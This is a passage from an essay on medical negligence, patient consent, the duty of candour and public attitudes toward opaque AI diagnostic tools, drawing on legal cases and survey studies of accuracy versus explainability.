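Berz imagines a tool that fails to flag a brain tumour. The doctor orders no more tests, and by the time anyone finds the tumour, the harm is irreversible. Berz thinks the doctor would normally have acted reasonably if a body such as NICE had endorsed the tool. The doctor might still be negligent if she used it for a purpose outside its instructions, used it on a kind of patient it had not been validated for, or ignored evidence that contradicted the result, such as a saliency map that pointed to the wrong place.

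Berz argues that when the consequences are grave, a doctor may be obliged to investigate further precisely because she can't discern a reason for the output. If an examination, scan or laboratory test independently confirms the output, relying on it is not negligent merely because nobody can explain it. Under this standard, a doctor can use a black box for a serious diagnosis, but she should confirm the answer when she can. For the disputed clot, ordering an angiogram would protect her against claims that she ignored a correct flag or followed a false one.

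Missing records could count against the hospital. In *Keefe*, an employer had failed to measure noise levels as the law required, so the court treated the worker's own evidence more favourably. Berz thinks courts could treat a hospital similarly if it should have kept a tool's outputs and did not. Under the AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems will have to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. Berz also wants doctors to record how they weighed the tool's advice. A note such as "flag reviewed, node known from biopsy, no clot seen" would help a radiologist far more than dismissing the alert without explanation.

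### How jurors judge these cases

Judges decide almost all medical negligence claims in England, but in the United States juries often do. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a story about a doctor choosing a drug dose with advice from AI. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably if he accepted the advice. When it recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose did not improve their judgement of him in the same way. This suggests that jurors may be less ready to punish doctors for following unusual AI advice than many lawyers had assumed.

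In a later experiment on diagnosis, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. If the AI had also missed the bleed, 50.0% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% if the AI had flagged it. For the cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%. Participants tended to be more lenient toward the radiologist when they were told how often the tool made mistakes.

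These were short written cases, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. But a radiologist who expects such reactions has a reason to order a scan for every flag, however weak. In the NHS chest X-ray study, only 18% of the tool's disputed nodule flags were correct, so with a similar tool many patients would have scans they didn't need. A hospital can reduce this pressure by publishing how often disputed flags are correct, so that a court can see what the radiologist knew.

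### What to tell the patient beforehand

Under *Montgomery*, a 2015 UK Supreme Court decision, doctors must tell patients about material risks, those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant. Berz applies this to AI and thinks patients are entitled to know when a tool plays a meaningful part in their diagnosis or treatment, especially if it largely replaces a doctor's judgement or makes up for missing expertise. They don't need the technical details, just as they don't need to know how a drug acts on the body.

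A known weakness may also be a material risk. If a tool is known to miss more heart attacks in women than in men, then on Berz's account a doctor who relies on it to send a woman home may have to tell her about it. If nobody has tested the tool separately on women, the duty may not arise, since Berz thinks that abstract uncertainty doesn't trigger it. A manufacturer that never checks for differences between groups therefore gives doctors less to disclose. Regulators can correct this problem by requiring the checks, as the TGA does when it asks which populations the data represent.

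Blackman and Veerapen discuss whether a patient can consent without knowing how a tool reached its diagnosis. They compare opaque AI with idiopathic disease, which has no known cause, and with diagnoses that doctors reach by ruling out the alternatives. Patients routinely consent to treatment in both cases, so consent doesn't require a complete explanation. The comparison fits the disputed clot less well, because a doctor who diagnoses by exclusion can at least list the tests that ruled out other diseases, whereas the radiologist has found nothing herself.

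The doctor can still tell the patient what matters for the choice, including how often such flags are right and, if treatment would start before another scan, the risk of bleeding. If she mentioned only "AI assistance", she would leave out the most important fact, that she disagreed with the software.

In an emergency, the patient may be unconscious, or there may be no time to discuss the software with her. The law then lets doctors treat her without consent, but this exception covers only what cannot wait. Doctors can tell a conscious patient with a suspected stroke about the software in one sentence on the way to the scanner, and they can tell an unconscious patient after she recovers. In the EU, Article 86 of the AI Act should eventually give her a right to an explanation afterwards if a triage system affected her care.

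### The duty of candour after harm

Ibrahim and Hudson argue that opacity causes its worst problems after something has gone wrong. In England, the legal duty of candour requires healthcare providers to apologise to the patient after a notifiable safety incident and give an account of the known facts. In Ibrahim and Hudson's sepsis case, investigators discover that beta blockers had slowed the patient's pulse. But they can't find out why the software discounted her confusion, and the manufacturer refuses to disclose how the model works.

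Ibrahim and Hudson distinguish this from ordinary medical uncertainty. Doctors often don't know why a patient deteriorated, but they can at least question the people who made the decisions. With an opaque tool, the obstacle comes from someone's design choices. They conclude that using such a tool in high-risk care is presumptively wrong if it foreseeably prevents doctors from justifying their decisions to patients.

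They say a meaningful explanation should identify the clinical features that drove the output, describe the reasoning in medical terms and state how reliable the tool is for patients like the one being assessed. It need not account for every weight in the network. Explanations should be better when possible harm is more severe or harder to reverse, when doctors have less freedom to overrule the tool, and when patients are more vulnerable. Under this scheme, SHAP values would be enough for a moderate-risk tool, such as one that monitors a chronic disease. High-risk diagnosis and triage would need reasoning that clinicians can follow and records of each case that investigators can audit.

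The legal duty is less demanding than this. Ibrahim and Hudson themselves say that it doesn't require certainty. A hospital would satisfy a duty to give the known facts by truthfully reporting that the software gave a low score, that staff delayed a senior review because of it, and that nobody knows exactly why the score was low. Their stronger conclusion depends on the ethical claim that patients are owed reasons as well as facts.

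Part of the problem in the example comes from the manufacturer's secrecy rather than the model's complexity. The manufacturer could let investigators rerun the model with a faster pulse entered, or with the patient's confusion left out, to see whether the score changes. The patient would then learn which facts about her affected the score, though not why the model treated them that way. A hospital can demand this access in its purchase contract.

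Ibrahim and Hudson accept that a high-performing opaque model may sometimes bring worthwhile benefits, so their presumption can be overridden. They don't say how large the benefit must be.

### Whether patients prefer accuracy or explanations

Much of this debate rests on assumptions about what patients want. Survey results differ, partly because the questions differ. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch et al., 2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. About 70% preferred explainable AI, even if it was slightly less accurate, and about 73% wanted doctors to lead the decisions. Patients in poorer health tended to have less favourable views of AI.

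This is the largest of these surveys, and it asked actual patients. But "slightly" could mean missing one more cancer in a thousand, or one more in twenty. Someone who says in a questionnaire that they would accept slightly lower accuracy might not do so after learning how many extra deaths it would cause.

An earlier Danish experiment made people choose between complete descriptions of AI systems. Ploug and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, varied six features, including accuracy, explanation and the severity of the disease. From the choices of 1,027 adults, they calculated how much each feature mattered:

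importance of a feature = (value of its best version − value of its worst version) / sum of these differences for all features

A doctor's responsibility for the final decision accounted for 46.8% of the total, explanation for 27.3% and testing for discrimination for 14.8%. Accuracy, severity and the type of decision together made up the remaining 11%.

The weight the formula gives accuracy depends on the versions on offer, so accuracy will seem unimportant if all the systems are fairly accurate, even if people care about it. A choice between systems that detect 60% and 95% of cancers would probably give it much more weight. The small weight for severity shows only that severity by itself had little effect on which systems people chose, and they may still want different explanations for different diseases.

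People who had more time to think tended to take the opposite view. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in artificial intelligence decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) describes two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors compared three systems that offered different combinations of accuracy and explanation. They favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but valued explanation at least as much as accuracy for recruiting staff and deciding how to deal with offenders. Thirty-six people can't represent a country, but unlike most survey respondents, these jurors had heard evidence and debated it.

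*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger et al., 2022) provides the most direct evidence on stakes, from seven studies with 2,475 participants. People rated interpretability as more important when the stakes were high. But when they had to trade accuracy for interpretability, high stakes made them favour accuracy. The studies covered many uses of AI, not just medicine, so patients facing a serious diagnosis might choose differently.

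This helps explain why both sides of the philosophical debate can claim public support. Someone who fears a fatal mistake wants an explanation, and for the same reason doesn't want a less accurate diagnosis. The Swedish respondents who demanded that AI catch every emergency were not asked to give up anything in return. A better survey would tell patients how many extra diagnoses each tool would miss and vary how dangerous the disease was. It would also offer a third option that few of these studies included, an unexplained answer that a doctor confirms with another test.
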